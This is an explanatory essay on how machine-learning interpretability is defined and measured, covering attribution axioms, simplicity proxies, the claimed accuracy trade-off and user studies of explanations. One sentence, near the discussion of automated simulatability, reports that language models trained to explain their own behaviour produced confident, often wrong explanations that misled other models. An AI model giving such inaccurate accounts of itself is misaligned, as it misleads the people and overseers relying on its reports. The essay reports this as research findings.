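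The other kind of argument is derivation, in which someone lists the conditions that any acceptable definition must meet and proves that only one formula meets them. Lundberg and Lee's proof about Shapley values has this form. But Sundararajan and colleagues also argued from axioms for Integrated Gradients, and the two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model's output is a × b², and both features rise from 0 to 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature changes second gets all the credit for the increase in output, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. Integrated Gradients gives one third to a and two thirds to b. Both results are mathematically sound, but the everyday idea of importance seems too vague to decide between the two sets of conditions.

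Bordt and colleagues are more positive about counterfactual explanations because the question these explanations answer is clear. The question is also narrow enough to be answered with a formula.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious attempt. They believe that four conditions are enough to define interpretability in general. The central condition is that the user can predict the model's outputs. Formally, running the model and translating its output into the user's own terms must always give the same result as translating the input into those terms and applying the user's mental model.

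Nobody could check this for every input, since there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require that the model first reduce its input to the information needed for the task. The remaining conditions are that the model's variables mean the same as the user's words for them, and that the model has a form the user can reason about.

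This definition is much more exact than "understandable by a human", but it still depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues take the properties of the user's mental models as given, so a user who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model. The same model could therefore be interpretable to a statistician but not to a refused applicant. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) states the designer's task as minimising prediction error, subject to the model being "interpretable" for the person or other entity that has to understand it. It calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question and proposes a theory to answer it.

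Sokol and Flach make the audience the centre of their account. They define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and write:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The equation describes someone reasoning about what is visible in the model, in light of what the audience already knows. It has no units and nobody can calculate anything with it, but it is useful for thinking about decision trees. A shallow tree is both transparent and explainable to a person who knows how to read one. Every question in a very deep tree is still visible, but most people can't reason about the whole tree, so they need an algorithm to pick out something useful, such as a nearby endpoint with a different prediction. Even small trees can mislead. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical training assumed that the feature at the top of a tree was the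 most important one.

Zhong also defines interpretability relative to an observer, as the degree to which that observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and says that this definition is not a measurement scale.

Some philosophers hold a similar view of explanation in general. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines which question it is. "Why was this applicant refused?" could mean "why this applicant, and not the neighbour with the same income and debt?", and the answer might then be the late payments. It could also mean "why refused, and not offered a smaller loan?" The loan formula doesn't contain the answer to that question, because the lender uses it only to approve or refuse.

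If explanation depends on context in this way, there will probably never be one measure of interpretability that suits every audience and question. Rudin's view that interpretability differs between domains leads to the same conclusion. Risk also depends on context, since the same classifier has a different risk in each population, but it is still exact. Similarly, a researcher who fixes an audience, a question and a test can count right answers, and Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed experiments of this kind in 2017. But the lender's future applicants are the obvious population for measuring risk, whereas interpretability has no equally obvious audience or question, and a result for data scientists may not hold for applicants.

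*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. In Carnap's terms, this puts fruitfulness first. This criterion is probably a better test of whether research is worth doing than of whether anyone has understood a model, because a decision can turn out well even if the explanation behind it was wrong.

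## Simplicity as a measure, and the claimed trade-off with accuracy

Interpretability has no agreed definition and isn't easy to compute, so most researchers who want to compare models use easily computed measures of simplicity as proxies. They report the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a decision tree, or the length of a rule list.

Rudin gives the usual justification for sparse models, which have few features or terms. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so a sparse model lets them see how its features work together. She considers sparsity a useful measure for much structured data, such as tables, but says it isn't useful in some domains.

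### What the counts capture

Each count measures a different kind of effort. The number of non-zero weights is how many facts a loan officer has to look up and multiply. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions needed for one prediction, while its number of nodes is closer to the effort of reading the whole tree. The length of a rule list limits how many conditions a person may have to check before a rule applies.

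Such counts are useful for comparing models within one family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods for building interpretable models on 216 datasets. The study capped decision trees at a depth of six, which allows at most 64 endpoints, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. LASSO, a method that pushes weights towards zero, kept fewer weights than ordinary linear regression and predicted about as well. GOSDT, which searches for provably optimal sparse trees, produced much smaller trees than the standard method and predicted only slightly worse.

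Nobody has a common unit for comparing simplicity across model families, such as a tree with twelve nodes and a formula with six weights. Billa and colleagues therefore compare different families only on how well they predict and how fast they train. Even within a family, two models with the same count can take different amounts of effort to understand, because a weight on "income squared times debt" counts as one term, just as a weight on income does.

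The lender could exploit this measure by combining its features into one. Suppose it defines a new feature S = 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt − 0.10 × late payments, with late payments capped at two as before, and stores S in its files. The loan model then becomes "approve if S is at least 0.05". It makes the same decisions with one feature instead of three, so it is simpler by this count. But a refused applicant who hears that S was −0.10 learns almost nothing. A count of features is informative only if the features mean something to the reader, and Rudin limits her claims about simple models to data with meaningful features. Even a meaningful feature that is unrelated to the target can get a large weight if it cancels noise in another feature.

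Counting terms also ignores their shape. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The loan formula is an example, with straight lines for income and debt and a line that goes flat after two late payments. Some additive models also include surfaces that depend on two features. Researchers usually call these "glass-box" models because anyone can plot the curves and surfaces. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the plots are often so jagged that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. A model with eight jagged curves has the same count as one with eight straight lines. Only experiments with people can show how much any of these differences matter to a user.

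### How hard it is to compute an answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity differently, by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. The models it covers take yes-or-no features and return yes or no.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: high income, low debt and no late payments. An applicant who meets none of them might ask:

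- **What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?** Here it is two features.
- **What is the smallest set of features that settles the decision, whatever the others are?** Low income and high debt are enough for a refusal, so the answer is again two.
- **How many applicants with some given features would the model approve?** Among the four possible applicants with late payments, it approves one.

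A person can work this out by hand for three features, but 100 features allow 2^100 possible applicants, so a computer needs a method that avoids checking them all. Whether such a method exists depends on the type of model. In the table, "fast" means computing time grows at most polynomially with model size. The other entries are classes of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

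| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Weighted sum with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |
| Count of approved cases | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first two questions are easy to answer for weighted sums because a computer can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then change or fix the strongest first. A neural network has no such ranking, since the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

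Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is strictly easier to answer for that class. By this definition, trees are more interpretable than neural networks for all three questions, and weighted sums are for two. This agrees with what most people in the field already believed. Whether trees or weighted sums are more interpretable depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a standard type of assumption, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36, at least for the smallest-change question and for networks whose weights have few digits.

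This measure is exact and requires no user survey, but it measures a computer's effort. A tree with a million endpoints still counts as easy for the smallest-change question, because a computer can go through them all quickly. Replacing "income" and "debt" with A and B doesn't change the measured difficulty either. The results concern the worst case for a whole class of models, so the lender can't use them to decide which of two particular trees is more interpretable. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the choice of questions, and don't claim it is the definitive notion of interpretability.

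Later work has extended the list of questions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers statements such as "even if you had earned £10,000 more, we would have refused you", and again finds that questions about them are easier to answer for trees and weighted sums than for neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) describes a case where this advantage largely disappears. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may describe an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, so one might use a neural network to screen out unrealistic cases. The questions then become about as hard as they would be for a neural network, even if the model making the decisions is a simple weighted sum.

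### The DARPA chart

If simpler models are easier to understand, choosing a model for its simplicity might mean accepting lower accuracy. The best-known chart of this supposed trade-off comes from DARPA's explainable AI programme, which began inviting proposals in 2016. The chart plots learning methods by prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, decision trees as the reverse, and the others in between.

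Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no quantities. Without a unit of explainability, one can't state how much accuracy one has to give up for a certain gain in explainability. Anyone could stretch part of the horizontal axis and make a steep loss of accuracy look gentle. A ranking of methods by explainability would support the weaker claim that the more explainable method is always the less accurate one, but the complexity results suggest that even the ranking of trees and linear models depends on what one wants to know.

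DARPA itself didn't present the chart as a measurement. The programme's industry-day slides, which are on DARPA's website (DARPA, 2025), label the horizontal axis "Explainability (notional)". A later presentation by Turek, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still includes the chart, and marks the trade-off as notional and the methods as "circa 2016".

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the horizontal axis has the wrong name. On one traditional account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. Replacing one law with ten narrower laws that together imply it makes the deduction longer, but the event is still deduced and therefore still explained. They make similar arguments for three other accounts of explanation and conclude that complexity makes a network harder to understand but not less explainable. They may be right about the word, but an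 axis called "understandability" would still need a unit.

Rudin also disputes that there must be a trade-off. She says that on structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones. For example, she reports that a list of three rules is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

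Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance much more by interpreting a model's results, correcting the data and retraining. The most accurate models they found were sparse. Interpretability improves accuracy in such a project because people who can read the model can also see what is wrong with the data.

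These examples refute the claim that a trade-off is inevitable, but they don't show how often one occurs. Re-arrest may be hard to predict from the available records, in which case every method will reach about the same accuracy. Rudin also accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

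### Interpretability as a restriction

Dziugaite and colleagues reason about the trade-off without defining interpretability, by studying how requiring it affects risk.

Suppose the lender considers a large class of models, H. The models in H that someone judges interpretable form a smaller class, H_I. For example, H could be all decision trees and H_I the shallow ones, or H_I could be the image classifiers whose saliency maps a panel of people finds sensible. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data. It applies to the model's written form, since two formulas can make identical predictions while only one is readable. The lender then trains by choosing the model with the fewest errors on its old loans, either from H or from H_I.

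The risk of the chosen model has two parts:

risk = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the additional risk that comes from choosing a model using a limited sample, which may make a worse model look like the best one.

Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good as the best one in H_I. Requiring interpretability can therefore raise approximation error but not lower it. Estimation error tends to fall, because a smaller class usually contains fewer bad models that could fit the sample by luck. Estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and risk in the class, and that gap can't be bigger in H_I than in H. The lender loses accuracy if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls.

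Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For example, 100 times as many cases would cut it to a tenth.

| | Full class H | Interpretable subset H_I |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 5% | 8% |
| Estimation error, original data | 8% | 2% |
| **Risk, original data** | **13%** | **10%** |
| Estimation error, 100 times more data | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| **Risk, 100 times more data** | **5.8%** | **8.2%** |

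On the original data, the restriction improves accuracy by three percentage points. With 100 times more data, it lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. Both classes have a risk of 9% at four times the original data. So two researchers could study the same two classes of models, on samples of different sizes from the same population, and correctly report opposite effects of interpretability. The full class may become the more accurate one with less data than this if it contains a nearly perfect model, because its estimation error can then fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

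The argument assumes only that interpretability rules out some models. It would apply equally if the lender accepted only models whose weights are even numbers. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a strength, since their conclusions hold under any definition that restricts which models are allowed. But the analysis can't show whether the models in H_I are understandable.

A restriction can also make training harder, even if it costs no accuracy in principle. Their example is a formula with three terms, such as:

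approve if (high income and low debt) or (no late payments and owns a home) or (low debt and long employment)

Most people could follow this rule. But if RP ≠ NP, as computer scientists widely assume, no algorithm can always find a formula of this form that labels a given set of old loans perfectly in polynomial time, even when such a formula exists.

The task becomes feasible if the computer is allowed to return the answer in another form. The formula is true exactly when, for every way of picking one condition from each bracket, at least one of the three holds. The example has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such triples, one of which is "high income or no late payments or low debt". The computer can start by requiring every possible triple and then delete each one that fails for some approved loan. The remaining triples together fit all the old loans. But 20 yes-or-no features give 40 conditions, counting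 negations, and 40³ = 64,000 starting triples, so the result may be far too long to read. This approach may also need more data, since the sample size needed for the guarantee grows with the cube of the number of features rather than in proportion to it.

In practice, Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT took roughly 100 times as long to train as the standard tree algorithm. But LASSO, which also favours sparse models, was among the fastest methods they tested, so searching for a simple model isn't always slow.

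### Measured gaps

Comparisons of simple and complex models on tabular data give mixed results, partly because researchers disagree about which models count as interpretable. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts David Hand's early finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

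Modern additive models also do well. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of them with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, and Billa and colleagues consider the results strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an additive model called the Explainable Boosting Machine has a better average rank on a collection of regression datasets than XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up many decision trees. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, the black box does better, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model.

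The gap varies across the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), which reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. XGBoost beats the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 to 0.042 on five datasets, and by 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two. The XNNTab model is a neural network that its designers classify as fully interpretable. If we accept that label, the gap to XGBoost is at most 0.064, and XNNTab is slightly ahead on one dataset. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on which models we judge to be interpretable, and F1 doesn't measure interpretability.

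*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) raises the same issue. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. The paper changes the network's last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of known labels. For a loan, the weights would show which old loans the prediction relied on. The paper uses perplexity as a proxy measure, which is roughly the number of old cases a prediction relies on, so ten equally weighted cases give a perplexity of ten. On 55 datasets the changed model is 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of the original. But the weights still depend on the network's earlier layers, and a loan officer can't check why the model treats two loans as similar.

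A stricter standard of readability can reduce accuracy more. On bike rental data, the Explainable Boosting Machine has a typical error of 99.8 if it uses only one curve per feature, and 49.4 if it may also learn surfaces for pairs of features. To keep the surfaces easy to read, Koike allows only smooth hills and valleys, 15 in total, and gets an error of 66.0. This is about a third higher than with unrestricted surfaces, but still much lower than with separate curves.

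The largest gaps appear on leaderboards. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets and rated models with Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means that a model should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. A default random forest, a black box made of many trees, is set at 1,000 points. On the first leaderboard, a tuned linear model had 919 points and the best models had about 1,569, which gives them odds of about 42 to 1 against the linear model. Black boxes have since improved. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report 1,676 points for their own foundation model, which ranked only 11th among 99 methods.

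However, Elo scores are based on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that is always 0.1 percentage points more accurate than another would win every comparison, but for many purposes the difference wouldn't matter. The leaderboard is good evidence that linear models usually lose, but a lender would need to know how much less accurate they are.

Some of these findings fit the account of approximation and estimation error. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where predictions depend on interactions among many features (approximation error) but remain competitive on small datasets. Billa and colleagues saw the same pattern with symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. It did very well on small datasets but fell behind other interpretable models on larger ones. Its formulas stayed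 very short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, and more training time didn't help.

Foundation models are an exception to this pattern. Erickson and colleagues found that these complex models do best on small datasets, where one would expect simple models to have the advantage. This is probably because foundation models have already learned from other tables, whereas the analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues assumes that the lender chooses a model using only its own old loans. This prior learning can give a foundation model a low estimation error even with few cases. The finding weakens one of the better arguments for simple models, that they are safer when data is scarce.

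### What the restriction model leaves out

Dziugaite and colleagues list several simplifications they make. They treat a model as either interpretable or not. They assume everyone accepts the same judgement, although a statistician and an applicant may disagree. The judgement applies to whole models, so it can't account for a huge tree whose individual predictions are easy to follow. It also can't depend on the training data, although in practice people often look at a trained model before deciding whether they understand it.

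Comparing H with H_I on one dataset also holds the data fixed. In the New York project, people read a model, found mistakes in the records and built better features, which changed both classes of models. The comparison can't represent this process, even though it is Rudin's main reason for expecting interpretable models to be more accurate in the end.

Post-hoc explanations mostly fall outside the analysis as well. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that many explainers work on any model, so using them doesn't restrict the choice of model. It remains uncertain whether the explanations are reliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tries to measure this by building a predictor from the explanations and testing how much worse it predicts than the black box. On its datasets, the loss is small. But Rudin's objection still applies, since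 a predictor can match a black box closely while relying on different features.

Fazelpour also argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not carry over to the decisions people make with it. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin says that courts expect judges to take the charge into account themselves, but many judges may not know that the score leaves it out. If a short rule list also left it out, a judge could see the omission and adjust for it, and might make better decisions than with a somewhat more accurate black-box score.

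## Measuring what people can do with an explanation

Feature counts and results about computing time describe a model, but interpretability is supposed to depend on the people who try to understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore proposed measuring it in experiments with people. Their definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", is no more exact than other definitions, but they wanted the experiments to provide measurable versions of it. They complained that researchers had mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it", which can't settle whether a model with few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

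Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding kind of evaluation tests explanations with experts doing their real task. For a diagnostic model, researchers would check whether doctors diagnose better with the explanations, and compare the benefit with that of explanations written by people. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task. The least demanding kind involves no people and uses a proxy measure, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They note that many researchers had simply claimed that some class of models was interpretable and then optimised within it.

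### Predicting the model

The best-known simplified task tests simulatability, which here means how well people can predict a model's output. Lipton used the word for a kind of transparency, but in an experiment it doesn't matter how people arrive at their predictions. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed input.

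If the refused loan applicant hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, they can probably guess that £50,000 would have been too. But they can't tell from this explanation what would happen if they earned £40,000 and halved their debt to £5,000. The formula gives 0.55, so the lender would approve.

A simulation test, in which a person predicts a model's outputs, supplies most of what a definition of interpretability lacks. Researchers run the model to get the right answers and count how many predictions match. The test works for any kind of model or explainer, but researchers still have to choose the people and the inputs.

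People can also do well on such a test without understanding the model. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who knows all the true labels can predict 90% of its outputs without any explanation. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that simulation gets easier when a model's predictions match what people already expect. *ALMANACS* (2023) describes a related problem. If a model is usually right, explanations that merely help people find the correct answer also help them predict the model's outputs, even if the explainer has no information about the model's internals.

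Hase and Bansal designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to rule out such shortcuts. They balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The score was the change in accuracy between the two rounds. Participants never saw explanations for the inputs they had to predict, because an explanation can give away the answer, as LIME can by showing the predicted probability.

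The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Of the five explanation methods, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 20.1. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests but not in forward tests. No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons. Even if no method had any effect, on average one would be significant at the 5% level, so two significant results are fairly weak evidence.

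Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. A combination of several methods got some of the highest ratings, but on the income data it improved participants' accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Catching the model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also use it better. They ran four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. The two-feature model added $350,000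 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind people who saw no weights. So showing people the whole calculation can make a model harder to simulate.

The people who were best at predicting the model's estimates did not follow them more closely. On ordinary apartments, their own estimates were about as far from the model's as the estimates of people who had the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

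The last apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model's prices were far too high. For one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the model's price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

The numbers probably distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a message that pointed out the layout removed the difference. Anchoring may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, people had to predict the model's output before they gave their own price, and someone who correctly predicts an inflated price then has that price in mind. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. But anchoring on their prediction of the model's output can't be the whole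 explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the prediction step and the disadvantage returned for people who didn't get the message.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a property that nobody can measure directly but that affects several measurable outcomes. They argue that people's behaviour should define it, rather than model builders' intuitions. Their results show how hard it would be to get a single interpretability score this way, because displaying the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

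Researchers can at least report the outcomes separately. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) score people's predictions, their understanding of the model and their ability to identify its errors. In a preliminary test with 42 people, they found no difference in user performance between a conversational assistant and a question-and-answer one.

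### Deciding with the model's advice

If an explanation is meant to help someone make a decision, researchers can also measure how accurate the decision is. Several early studies found that explanations improved accuracy. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than the people it assisted. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate without help and 74.6% accurate with the AI, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Because the AI was so much more accurate than people, anything that made them agree with it more often would have looked like a good explanation.

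Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. One task was to judge whether beer reviews were positive. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When the display also highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential, they were right 88% of the time. The other tasks used book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when an expert had written the explanation.

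Explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. People could also value explanations that didn't help them. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one kind of expert-written explanation found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Conversely, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which encouraging people to deliberate made them rely less on wrong advice but rate the experience less favourably.

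*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. With a more detailed display, which broke down the AI's advice by type of data and explained it, people mostly just agreed with the AI more often. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. These rates imply that overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was correct. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same rates would have barely raised accuracy, from 55.8% to 56.4%.

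However, overriding more wrong advice isn't always a sensible goal. Researchers often define "appropriate reliance" as agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman called this definition incoherent. Someone who correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than they are should follow it, but most researchers would call this over-reliance if the AI turned out to be wrong. In the experiment with the detailed display, a person who followed all the advice would have overridden none of the AI's mistakes but still been 75% accurate, better than either group.

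The average benefit of explanations across studies is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations outperformed people without help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who had only the predictions by 0.09 standard deviations. On the beer reviews, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about five points, this would be less than half a percentage point. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

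An average this small could still hide conditions in which explanations help. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies, noting whether participants were told the right answer after each case. They compared people working with an AI to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

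It makes sense that people need feedback to learn when to rely on an AI, but only ten of the studies gave feedback and none varied it experimentally, so the difference may have another cause. Bansal and colleagues gave people immediate feedback on the reviews, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score.

Some explanations clearly help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5% right, and those who also saw explanations from a language model got 72.5% right. The second group was the best at following correct advice and recovering from wrong advice, and reported the most trust. It isn't obvious why these explanations worked so well, since expert explanations in the same study led to only 55.5%, and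 the written arguments that Bansal and colleagues used for LSAT questions didn't help significantly. In *Knowing (not) to know*, experts who could delegate prediction tasks to an AI judged their own ability more accurately if they had seen explanations of how it made predictions.

### Objections to testing on people

Once someone has labelled a test set, measuring accuracy on it costs almost nothing. Experiments on people cost more and often need ethical approval. For a study of one pricing task, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid about $7,300 in total to lay people recruited online, whose time costs far less than doctors' time.

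Some researchers save money by replacing human participants with language models in simulation tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make their predictions without using the explanation. Results can also depend on which model is given the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger models, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

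Participants also differ in which explanations they prefer. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a neural network recognised animals in photos. People with experience of explainable AI preferred a different method from people without it, so a researcher could reverse the ranking of two explainers by recruiting different people. The apartment experiments have the same limitation, since they tested lay people on a single pricing task, and data scientists or estate agents might behave differently.

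Some choices in the animal survey correlated strongly with the features people expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes. If the network had recognised the tiger from the grass behind it, an explanation that highlighted the stripes would have been popular even though it was false. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) warns that this could distort the whole field. Explainers that suit human preferences would get better scores, later researchers would build on them, and the explanations would gradually become more persuasive and less accurate.

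This is a strong objection to satisfaction surveys but a weaker one to simulation tests, because false explanations often lead to false predictions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a language model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A user would expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says otherwise, the test exposes the false explanation, even though the original answer was correct. But a false explanation can still pass if it names features that correlate with those the model actually uses, as in Rudin's re-arrest example.

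Experts may also reject a true explanation because it looks wrong. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model may use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use this example of a suppressor variable in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They warn that people may dismiss a model as wrong if its explanation highlights features they know are unrelated to the disease. Of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% checked explanations against expert knowledge. Such a check would count against an explanation that correctly showed that the model uses age.

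### Stating the task

These objections apply mainly to claims that an explanation is good in general. A lender could make a narrower claim, such as that its loan officers will predict defaults more accurately if they see SHAP scores next to the model's prediction. It could then choose at random which officers see the scores, give both groups old applications with known outcomes, and compare how many each group gets right. The result might not hold for another lender's officers, but the experiment could prove the claim wrong.

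*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes this approach more precise by defining the value of an explanation as the expected improvement it allows in a specified decision. Suppose the officers are right 80% of the time without SHAP scores and 82% with them, while an ideal decision-maker with the same information could reach 90%. The behavioural value of the scores is two percentage points out of a possible ten. If the ideal decision-maker could also reach only 82%, training the officers to read the scores would not improve their decisions, and the lender would need a more informative explanation.

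Researchers must still choose the task, and they choose very different ones. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 papers with user studies and groups their measures of explainability into six categories.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to eventually combine results from separate tasks in a large table, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's measured performance in the cells. Statistical analysis might then show which tasks need similar explanations, perhaps because the users have similar expertise or equally little time. Researchers could use these similarities to predict which method would work on a new task before running an experiment. But each cell requires its own study with real users, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the table to be expensive to fill.

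## Scoring explanations for faithfulness and correctness

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers use automated tests of explainers instead. They usually try to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and only 11% included a user study. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 23.5% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

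Researchers use explainers because they don't know which features are important to a model, so they have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Instead, they change the input, the training data or the model itself, and check whether the effect is what they would expect if the explanation were faithful.

### Deleting important features

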